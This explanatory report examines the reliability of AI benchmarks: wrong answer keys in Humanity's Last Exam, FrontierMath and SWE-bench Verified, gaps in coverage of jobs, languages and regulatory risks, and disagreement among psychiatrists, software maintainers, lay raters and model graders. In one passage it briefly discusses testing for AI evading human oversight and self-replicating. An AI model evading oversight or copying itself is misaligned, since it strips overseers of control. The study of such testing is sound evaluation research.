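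Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, went through all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the change in scores is a better guide to how many faults mattered. Correcting the benchmark raised models' scores on the text-only questions by 8 to 12 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on those where the team had changed the problem or the answer. These figures are consistent if the team made such changes to about a quarter of the text-only questions.

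One of the corrected answers concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes words, and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asks how often the target accepts the draft's words if the same model does both jobs. The official answer was less than 100%, because two routines on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, since in theory the two copies give every word the same probability. An engineer who has watched such a system run could defend the original answer, so the question may be partly at fault for not specifying whether it meant theory or practice.

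Auditors' ability to tell whether an answer is wrong depends on the subject and on the experts they have. Among the questions that failed their first check, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba found that over a third of the mathematics answers were plainly wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they couldn't settle about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. The unsettled questions may therefore include many more wrong answers, and the team labelled each one with the kind of specialist who could settle it.

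All the models in their results table scored higher on the repaired questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, answered 52% of the repaired questions correctly, against 43% overall. The filter would produce this pattern, because an easy question could get into the exam if its key was wrong. Another possible explanation is that Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find errors, and so may have moved some keys towards answers that the models shared. Two expert teams independently proposed each repair and Alibaba's experts made the final choice, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, which were among those tested.

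A small error rate among the submissions would explain the audits' results. About 19% of the logged submission attempts for Humanity's Last Exam passed the model check. If 95% of the faulty questions passed, and later review removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, a starting error rate of 3% would produce the organisers' figure of 15.4%. FutureHouse blamed the benchmark's incentives, which probably did make the problem worse. Contributors earned prizes and authorship only from questions that models failed, so a mistaken answer key could help them without their knowing it.

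An audit of the rejected questions would show how much of the problem the filter caused. In the worked example, only 25 of the 7,625 rejected questions (0.3%) have wrong answer keys. If the questions rejected from Humanity's Last Exam had wrong keys nearly as often as the accepted ones, the difficulty of the subjects would explain the errors better than the filter would.

### Faults in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

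FrontierMath is much smaller than Humanity's Last Exam but has a higher error rate. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a thorough human review, Epoch released a new version in June that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

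Epoch's changelog gives these totals but doesn't list what was wrong with each problem, so 42% isn't necessarily the share of wrong answers. It also doesn't show whether selecting for difficulty caused the errors. The effort of checking might be enough to explain them. If a problem takes a specialist two days to solve, independently checking the answer may also take two days, and few reviewers will spend that long on someone else's problem. A model can attempt every problem in the benchmark and flag for review the ones where its answer differs from the key.

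SWE-bench Verified shows that faults can also survive a large screening by people who know the subject. Its tasks are real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model solves a task if its repaired code passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three of them reviewed each task, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and OpenAI kept 500.

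In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required particular details of the code and so rejected other repairs that worked.

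OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, which would be about 16% of the benchmark if the other 362 were all sound.

The same filtering effect occurs in SWE-bench Verified, even though OpenAI didn't build it by keeping the problems models failed. As models learned to solve the sound problems, faulty ones made up a growing share of those left unsolved. When the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, small differences in their scores may depend on which faulty tests each one happens to pass. Replacing the benchmark doesn't necessarily solve this. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, which its makers had designed as an improvement, and found about 30%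 of its 731 public tasks broken.

The same arithmetic suggests a cheaper way to use experts' time. Benchmark organisers could review every question quickly and then, as stronger models appear, pay several specialists to solve from scratch the questions that all of those models fail. *Beyond Accuracy* found two wrong answer keys with a small version of this method. The method would miss any question where the models share the question writer's mistake, so the specialists should also check a random sample of the questions that models appear to get right.

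## What do specialist-built tests leave out?

Even a benchmark with a flawless answer key can leave out most of a job, a language or a kind of risk. Researchers look for these gaps by taking a list made for another purpose, such as a government's catalogue of occupations, and checking how much of it the benchmarks cover. The result depends on which list and benchmarks they choose and how readily they count an item as covered.

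### Jobs and work activities

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared tests of AI agents with the American labour market. An agent is a system that works through a task step by step in an environment such as a web browser. The researchers gathered 43 work-related agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. For the labour market, they used O\*NET, a US government database that covers 1,016 occupations. To save money, they sampled 10,288 tasks, usually about 300 from each large benchmark. GPT-5 then assigned each sampled task to every occupational field and work activity it seemed to involve.

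The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American employment. Other fields also do most of their work on computers but supply very few tasks. Management work is 88% digital and supplies 1.4% of the examples, or about 270. Legal work is 70% digital and supplies 0.3%, or about 60. Architecture and engineering, at 71% digital, supply 0.7%. (These are shares of 19,179 examples, which is more than the sample contained, so the team probably counted a task once for each field it touched.)

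People who checked a sample of GPT-5's assignments accepted about 90% of them. They judged its answers instead of making their own assignments first, which tends to raise agreement. An error rate near 10% could easily double a share as small as 0.3% or reduce it to zero, but it couldn't close the gap between management and computing.

The tasks concentrate on two of 41 work activities, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues stress that these account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighted by how much each activity matters in each job, but those shares are typical, since the average across all 41 is 2.4%. A more serious gap is that the tasks include almost no activities that involve dealing with other people.

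Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 public benchmarks into the same 41 activities and found tests for only 24. The other 17 are physical or managerial, such as staffing, coaching and negotiating. Wang and colleagues found at least one task for 35 of the 41, using about a tenth as many benchmarks. They included tests with robots and simulated social situations, which may explain part of the difference. Different counting rules probably explain much of the rest, because Hudson classified each benchmark by what it mainly measures, whereas GPT-5 listed every activity a task involved.

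The low figures for law and management apply only to agent tests. Wang and colleagues point out that older, single-question benchmarks cover many of the neglected fields well. MMLU, for example, includes law exams. Few tests have an agent carry out a piece of legal work from start to finish. A field's share of tests also doesn't need to match its share of jobs. A buyer might learn a good deal from the 270 management examples if they were realistic and varied.

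### Working with other people

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee in human resources who has to work out colleagues' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, and the memories of a consultant and several former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some are confidential. Barres and colleagues call this organisational difficulty, as distinct from the technical difficulty of the task. They list six conditions that produce it: dependence on other people's work, scattered or contradictory information, limits on who may decide, timing, conflicting interests, and circumstances that change during the work.

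They used Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, to search the papers describing 997 benchmarks for these conditions. Of these benchmarks, 522 were prominent, meaning that a major index listed them, a leading conference singled them out, or at least two of five AI companies reported them. Among the prominent benchmarks, 60% had papers that mentioned at least one condition, 23% built one into the test, and 16% reported a separate result for one. The built-in versions were often simple. Authority appeared in 27 benchmarks, most often as a written policy that the agent had to follow. Only four had a colleague who held information that the agent needed.

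These conditions can change a model's score considerably. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the agent either carries out the steps itself or guides a customer through some of them. Guiding the customer cut the success rate by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini, both 2025 models.

The 23% is approximate. A second run on 40 benchmarks matched 94% of the first run's verdicts on what each test had built in. Chance alone would produce about 86% agreement, because the model gave a positive verdict in only 7.5% of the possible cases among the prominent benchmarks. A benchmark's paper may also not describe everything in its tasks. Two of the study's four authors work for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce material for AI developers and could profit from demand for more elaborate tests.

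### Risks named in EU rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names capabilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should assess. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks against 13 of these capabilities and nine tendencies. They found none on evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or automated AI research. Only 31 concerned offensive hacking, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

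The zeros are believable, since a written exam question can hardly show whether a model would copy itself to another computer. But the zeros describe six benchmarks, and Prandi and colleagues overreach in applying them to the whole "evaluation ecosystem". Their study left out coding tests and a biosecurity test that their own survey found at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues collected include MLE-Bench and MLGym, which test machine-learning research or engineering. State institutes and nonprofit testers also examine dangerous capabilities directly. A regulator should therefore not accept a high MMLU score as evidence about loss of control, but shouldn't conclude that nobody tests for it.

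Some of the positive figures are doubtful. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions. Its labels agreed well with experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions (0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, corrected for chance), but only 30 of those came from Humanity's Last Exam. In the full run, it labeled 1,852 of that exam's 2,500 questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe of questions about topics such as hummingbird tendons or Biblical Hebrew. It also labeled more than half of all the questions as tests of hallucination, because a wrong answer to a factual question can look like a fabrication.

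### Languages and cultures

Developers often test models in other languages by translating MMLU, whose questions come from English-language sources. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) asked 200 annotators to read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects. At least three people read each question and voted on whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. They judged that 28% did, with 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science, technology and mathematics.

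Of the questions that depend on a region, 64.5% are about North America and 20.4% are about Europe. Of those that depend on a culture, 86.5% are about Western culture, and about three-quarters of these require knowledge of the United States. One set of ethics questions requires the model to apply American moral standards, so a faithful translation into Yoruba still tests the model on American morals.

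The introduction to *Global MMLU* overstates the finding by describing the 28% as questions that need knowledge of Western cultures. The 28% includes questions about any culture or region, and fewer than half of them involve culture. Singh and colleagues' detailed figures imply that about 11% of the sample needs Western cultural knowledge and about 16% needs knowledge of North America or Europe, with some questions in both groups.

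Singh and colleagues also split the full sample into questions that depend on culture, region or dialect and questions that don't. They ranked 14 models on each set and compared both rankings with the ranking on the full sample. The culture-dependent questions produced more changes of rank, an average of 5.7 against 3.4 for the other questions. Some of that difference was inevitable, because the other questions make up 72% of the full sample and so largely determine the overall ranking. The culture-dependent set is also smaller, and more than half of it comes from the humanities, which could also have affected the ranks. Comparing it with random sets of the same size and subject mix would show how much of the change is due to culture.

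The team released a version of MMLU in 42 languages, with better translations for many of them. It also labels the culture-dependent questions, so researchers can report scores on those separately from the rest. Better translation doesn't add the material MMLU lacks, however, so a Nigerian law student taking the test would still get questions about American law.

### Three explanations for the gaps

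Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers favour work that is easy to describe in a written instruction and easy to mark. They don't test this, and two other explanations would fit the same pattern. Designers may write tests about the work they know, which for most of them is computing. Or they may focus on commercially valuable work, because AI companies commission the tests and customers use them to choose products.

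Experienced professionals wrote GDPval's tasks, and it has the widest coverage in Wang and colleagues' study, which seems at first to support the explanation based on designers' backgrounds. The counts below come from that study's percentages.

| Benchmark | Occupational fields covered (of 23) | Work activities covered (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 11 | 24 |
| GAIA | 11 | 11 |
| TheAgentCompany | 7 | 23 |
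| SWE-bench | 3 | 7 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 13 | 35 |

But OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations, so its range of fields reflects the company's plan more than the writers' training. GAIA, a test of general AI assistants by a team of AI researchers, covers as many fields. Barres and colleagues found that GDPval includes none of their six organisational conditions. Its writers had surely spent years waiting for approvals and chasing colleagues for information, but OpenAI asked for self-contained requests with all the files attached. Experts also wrote Humanity's Last Exam, which had no questions on the three capabilities that Prandi and colleagues found missing. In both cases, the organisers decided what a task could look like before the experts supplied the content.

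Ignorance of how offices work probably isn't the explanation either, since 60% of the prominent benchmarks' papers mention an organisational condition. But a designer can mention approval chains in an introduction without knowing enough to build a realistic one into a test, so designers' backgrounds may still matter.

Ease of marking seems to explain the difference between GAIA and GDPval better. GAIA's questions have short answers that a computer can check, while GDPval's main results come from experts who compare finished work. The two cover the same number of fields, but GAIA covers fewer than half as many activities. This suggests that automatic marking limits the range of activities in a test more than the range of fields. Comparing two benchmarks can't settle this, especially since they differ in other ways too.

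However, difficulty of marking can't be an absolute barrier. Barres and colleagues also examined 523 conference benchmarks that involved organisations or games, and 57% of these reported a separate result for at least one of the six conditions. The team says such benchmarks are rarely prominent, but few benchmarks of any kind are. Conferences singled out 42 of the 523 (8%), compared with 321 of all 6,181 benchmark papers (5%), so reviewers don't seem to penalise benchmarks for organisational content.

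There is little evidence on buyers. If companies' commercial interests caused the shortage of organisational conditions, the benchmarks in their model reports should have fewer such conditions than the benchmarks that conferences reward. The share is 22% for both groups and 23% for the industry indices. Few of the conference papers also belong to another group, so overlap doesn't explain the similarity. Academics might still be following standards that companies set, as Branford and Kraft argue.

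Firms that use AI models don't seem to be getting the tests they want. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, found few widely used benchmarks for compliance, financial crime or Australian regulation. A bank could write its own, but each model would have to pass security and supplier checks before the bank could test it, and new models appear faster than staff can complete these checks. Hudson's method therefore combines public benchmarks, giving less weight to those that few developers report. A specialised compliance test would get little weight, a limitation Hudson acknowledges. This is one author at one bank, but it suggests that if buyers influence what gets tested, the AI companies that commission benchmarks have more influence than the firms that use the models.

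The change over time is also evidence against designers' backgrounds being the main cause. Only one of the 49 prominent benchmarks from before 2023 had an organisational condition built in, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026. Benchmark designers' training has probably not changed that much in a few years. Over the same period, companies began to sell agents, models became able to attempt longer tasks, and language models became good enough to play the customer or colleague in a test. Part of the rise is also due to index compilers now favouring agent benchmarks.

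On this evidence, what a test leaves out depends more on the occupations and format the organisers choose than on the question writers' training. Ease of marking probably explains much of that choice. The writers' backgrounds may matter more when organisers leave the choice open. MMLU's American slant could come from compilers using the exams they knew, but it could also come from the large supply of American exams with published answers.

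### A study that could separate them

Existing benchmarks differ in who designed them, how they are marked and who funded them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor. Researchers could instead recruit 48 small teams to write new tests of the same jobs, such as software developer, housing lawyer and office manager. Half the teams would be made up of machine-learning researchers, and half of people who do the job, with an engineer to build what they design. Within each group, half the teams could write only tasks that a computer can mark, while the rest could use paid experts as graders. Half would take their brief from a company that sells models, and half from an organisation that might use one.

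This gives eight combinations with six teams each, two per job. If every team wrote 30 tasks, the study would produce 1,440, slightly more than GDPval has. The researchers could randomly assign the marking rule and the brief but not people's training, so they would need to match the teams on budget and test-writing experience.

Before the teams started, other people in the three jobs would keep work diaries for a month. Coders who didn't know which team had written which task would then match the tasks to the diaries. If background is the main cause, the practitioners' tests should cover more of the diaries under either marking rule and either brief. If marking is the main cause, both kinds of team should cover more when they can use human graders. If buyers are the main cause, coverage should change with the brief.

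The causes could also interact. Practitioners might write broader tests than researchers only when they have human graders, because without graders both groups have to leave out the same things. Comparing averages would hide this, so whoever runs the study would need to compare the eight combinations separately. Six teams in each might be too few to detect anything but a large difference.

An easier first step would be to ask GDPval's writers which parts of their working week they left out of their tasks, and why. If most said that the format could not include a phone call or a disagreement with a colleague, recruiting more experts under the same rules would do little to broaden what the test covers.

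### Would different designers change the rankings?

Tests built by new designers might cover more of a job and still rank the models in the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. If these labels are meaningful, two reasoning tests should produce more similar rankings than a reasoning test and a knowledge test. The team dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of answer-format problems.

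The labels made little difference for capability tests. Except for summarisation, tests of different abilities often ranked the models as similarly as tests of the same ability did. A statistical model with one shared ability also predicted answers to individual knowledge and reasoning questions about as well as a model with two separate abilities. A new capability test of a similar kind would therefore probably rank models much as existing tests do, whoever wrote it.

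By contrast, two safety tests of bias, or two of whether a model refuses harmful requests, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, because "bias" may cover several distinct problems. But the choice of definition can determine which model looks safest, so a company that picks the test can pick one on which its model scores well. Designers with different backgrounds would probably have more influence on safety tests than on another reasoning test.

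BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias, and BBQ also supplied about 96% of the bias questions in Prandi and colleagues' six benchmarks. Much of the apparent testing for bias may therefore measure reasoning instead.

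The format of a test also mattered. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. If that holds more widely, changing who writes a multiple-choice test could affect the ranking less than changing its format.

These results have limited bearing on tests that differ more radically. Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that need human graders, involve more than one exchange with the model or use a non-Latin script. Housing advisers or Amharic speakers might well write tests of these kinds. The open models in the study also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest will beat the smallest at almost anything. This makes the capability rankings more alike, and the team didn't remove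 the effect. The rankings might agree much less if they covered only five leading models, which are the ones a buyer would compare.

Two tests can rank models in the same order but give them very different scores. Suppose two models score 90% and 85% on the tenancy statute questions, and 55% and 50% in the advisers' conversations. The first model scores higher on both tests, which is all a charity needs to know if it has already decided to use one of the two. A charity that is still deciding whether tenants can rely on a model also needs to know that the better one scored 55% in the conversations.

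## How much does the verdict depend on who grades?

Anyone who marks a multiple-choice test with the same key gets the same score, but two housing advisers grading a conversation may disagree about whether the model asked about the deposit clearly enough. Researchers have measured such differences among psychiatrists, software maintainers and members of the public. In some cases, changing the grader would turn most passes into fails.

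### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how much more often graders give an answer the same mark than they would by chance. Suppose two housing advisers grade the same 100 answers from a model, and each passes 90.

| | Second adviser passes | Second adviser fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First adviser fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

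The advisers agree on 84 answers, which sounds good. But if each had passed 90 answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, passing 81 together (0.9 × 0.9) and failing 1 together (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, shows how far graders get from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

Eighteen answers got a fail from at least one adviser, but only two got a fail from both. If each adviser had passed 50 answers and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68. Raw agreement is therefore a poor guide when most answers pass, which happens more often as models improve. But a few marks can change kappa a lot here too. If both advisers had failed the same four answers instead of two, and each had still given the same number of fails overall, kappa would have tripled to 0.33. Readers can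 judge the result better if they see the whole table.

Researchers often measure agreement between graders who rate on a scale with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. Another measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when graders disagree more than they would by chance.

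### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, self-harm and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote the replies, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model wrote each one. After spending 90 minutes together going through the scales and comparing practice ratings, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, producing 8,640 ratings in total.

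| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers (lowest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Active listening (highest) | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| All eight pooled | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Under the guidelines the team used, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. On every factor, the ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings was below 0.40 and the alpha was well below 0.67. This may be partly because the replies were similar in quality, since the ICC falls when there is little real difference to detect. The average deviation among the three psychiatrists was only about half a point on the five-point scale.

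However, the choice of psychiatrist would have decided the outcome on the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a reply explains the limits of an AI. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while psychiatrist A's marks were spread over 3, 4 and 5. With a pass mark of 3, every reply would pass under A and at most 28 would pass under C.

Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha on this factor to mean that one psychiatrist scored low where another scored high. Psychiatrist C more likely used a lower part of the scale, since alpha counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement, and the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive. A constant gap has little effect on how models rank but a large effect on whether any of them is judged good enough.

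In interviews afterwards, A reported first checking whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared more about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a model often can't know. C gave a high mark for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

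Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different clinical frameworks, and they doubt that more calibration would help. The interviews support this well for C's marks on boundaries, but less well for the other factors. The calibration session allowed about 11 minutes per factor, and nobody tested whether a more specific rubric would have changed the marks. The psychiatrists also explained their approach only after rating, so they may have been justifying habits with principles they thought of later. Each of them rated each reply only once, so the study can't show how consistently they would have marked the same reply.

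Three raters also can't show how common each view is. Only one psychiatrist represents each framework, so the study can't separate the effect of a "safety-first" framework from A's personal leniency. The team chose psychiatrists with different specialities and orientations, which probably increased disagreement, and all three had trained in the United States. Jafari and colleagues fairly call the result an "existence proof", since it shows that trained experts can disagree this much but not that they usually do.

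The paper is also inconsistent in two places. Its abstract says graders disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but the full results show slightly more disagreement about replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602 points, against 0.598 for suicide). They disagreed least about ADHD, at 0.461. The paper defines 5 as the best mark on every factor, but later treats high marks on the harm factors as signs of more harm. C gave the highest marks on those factors, so it is unclear whether C thought the replies were more dangerous or safer than the others did.

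### Automated tests and software maintainers

Computer code seems easier to grade than a reply to someone in distress because automated tests can check it, as they do in SWE-bench Verified. But the maintainers who decide which changes a software project accepts also care whether other people can read and extend the code. METR has compared these two standards twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none that a project could have accepted without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, for tasks that had taken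 human maintainers 1.3 hours. The result is preliminary because there were few attempts and none of the reviewers were maintainers.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging means accepting it.) Most of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change.

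The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR used this figure to adjust the models' results, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the tests.

The adjustment is approximate, partly because 47 changes are a small sample. The true acceptance rate for human-written code could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the model in the example could score anywhere from 62% down to 42%. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes. The human authors could revise their work after feedback, while the models had one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompts might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and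 later models may do better.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had passed faulty work. They rejected others that worked but were badly written, which the tests weren't designed to detect. GPT-5 had more changes rejected for poor code quality than the Claude models did, so the choice of grader can also affect which model looks better.

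The opposite error, where tests reject a valid change, seemed rare. Maintainers found it in only one of 27 problems where models' code had failed the tests. OpenAI found it much more often in its audit of SWE-bench Verified, but had deliberately chosen problems that a model had repeatedly failed.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though their own projects had once accepted all of them. They judged about 85% of these changes to be at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. Experienced people can agree that work is nearly good enough and still disagree about whether to accept it.

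### Raters' backgrounds

The psychiatrists and maintainers were all specialists. Other studies have tested whether ordinary people judge a model differently from specialists, or from one another. Most of these studies are about harm, which is more a matter of personal judgement than whether an answer is correct, so their results may not apply to a mathematics test.

An early example is the DICES dataset, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Most such projects use three to five raters per conversation, but for one set of 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues hired 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to each rate all of them. They then removed the raters who had worked carelessly, which left 104.

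Google's own safety experts rated the same conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority view in 34% of cases. Only the experts judged 30% of the conversations unsafe, and only the crowd judged another 4% unsafe. The chatbot's rate of unsafe conversations is therefore 26 percentage points higher when the experts grade it than when the crowd does.

Ratings from a large group also show how much a small panel's verdict depends on chance. If 40% of people consider a reply unsafe, a majority will call it unsafe in about 35% of randomly chosen panels of three. The choice of statistic also affected which group of raters agreed most among themselves. Latine raters ranked first on one measure, and White raters on two others.

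In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, scoring separately how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. When rating how harmful they found the images themselves, Black raters averaged 1.09 and White raters 0.70, while women averaged 0.98 and men 0.77. Raters' backgrounds made less difference when they judged how others would see the images. The gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.39 to 0.19, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.21 to 0.08.

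The researchers suspected that people might be more sensitive to images of their own group, but removing the sexual and gender-related images barely changed how women's and men's answers to the two questions differed. Averages can also hide strong disagreements over particular images. For one image whose prompt included a racial slur against Black people, every Black rater chose "safe" and every other rater chose "unsafe".

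The raters' comments suggest another source of disagreement. Many raters found distorted faces disturbing, or even saw them as a sign of pain, where a developer would probably see a technical fault. A rater who marks such an image as harmful may be responding to something the official categories leave out, or may be recording poor image quality as harm.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't collect demographic information about their expert raters, so they can't tell whether experts and lay participants differed because the experts knew the safety policy or because the two groups had different backgrounds. The same doubt applies to the 34% in DICES, since the experts there wrote the rating guidelines and could have differed from the crowd in other ways. A study could separate the two explanations by training half of a diverse group of lay participants in the policy. If the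 trained half then agreed with the experts, knowledge of the policy would be the likely cause.

### When wording changes the rating

Including more kinds of people makes most sense if their ratings reflect views they actually hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's ratings.) Survey researchers have long found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

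The team tested this with ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning and compared how the same person had rated both. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. In another dataset, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

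When the team removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. Raters' demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so an organiser couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular group.

This is good evidence that organisers should check lay ratings, but weaker evidence for ignoring them. In 70.8% of the comparisons, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, so most people responded mainly to the content. Three pairs of requests are also a small sample for estimating a general rate, and a rater could reasonably see a difference between requests that the researchers considered equivalent. Most importantly, experts didn't take the same test. Psychiatrists might also change their ratings when a reply is worded differently, and Jafari and colleagues couldn't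 have detected this with a single round of ratings.

Removing inconsistent raters can favour strict ones, whether or not they read carefully. Someone who gives every request 100, for example, is perfectly consistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the rest. A fairer check would also include pairs of requests that clearly differ in harm, to see whether each rater notices the difference.

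### Language models as graders

Developers increasingly use language models to grade because human graders are slow and expensive. In 2025, METR left open how well models could judge the less clear-cut qualities that automatic tests miss. Evaluators usually check this by comparing a model's marks with an expert's, but a high rate of agreement can be as misleading as it was for the housing advisers.

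The psychiatrists' marks for boundaries show why. A program that gave every reply a 2, without reading any of them, would match C 92% of the time, but its kappa with C would be zero. It would never match A. Its developer could truthfully advertise that it "agrees with a psychiatrist 92% of the time", and a buyer would learn almost nothing about how well it grades.

A useful comparison needs several experts. If two experts agree with each other at a kappa of 0.3 and the model agrees with each of them at 0.3, the model could replace one of the experts without lowering agreement, but it still wouldn't be reliable enough to decide whether a chatbot is safe. Averaging the experts' marks first would hide this problem, because the model would be compared with a single average that might match no expert's standard.

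The comparison also has to use the kind of material the model will grade. In Prandi and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched experts well on a sample of questions, but seems to have mislabelled much of Humanity's Last Exam, which the sample barely covered. Before relying on a model to grade medical replies, evaluators should therefore compare its grades with clinicians' grades on medical replies, and separately check the rare failures that matter most.

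### Wrong marks, different standards and unclear rubrics

The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. Suppose one housing adviser fails an answer because she has misread the date on the notice. She will probably change her mark when a colleague points out the mistake. Better instructions, a second reader and occasional checks against known answers would prevent or catch most errors of this kind. Faulty tests that pass broken code need similar checks, and then someone has to fix the tests.

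Now suppose both advisers have read the case correctly, but one wants the model to send every tenant to a lawyer, while the other thinks this would discourage tenants who can't afford one. Both standards are defensible. Averaging the marks would produce a score that reflects neither, and adding a third adviser would only decide which standard gets the majority. The evaluator should report the results under each standard, or choose one openly and explain why it suits the evaluation's purpose. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, and sending the answers they disagree on most for further human review.

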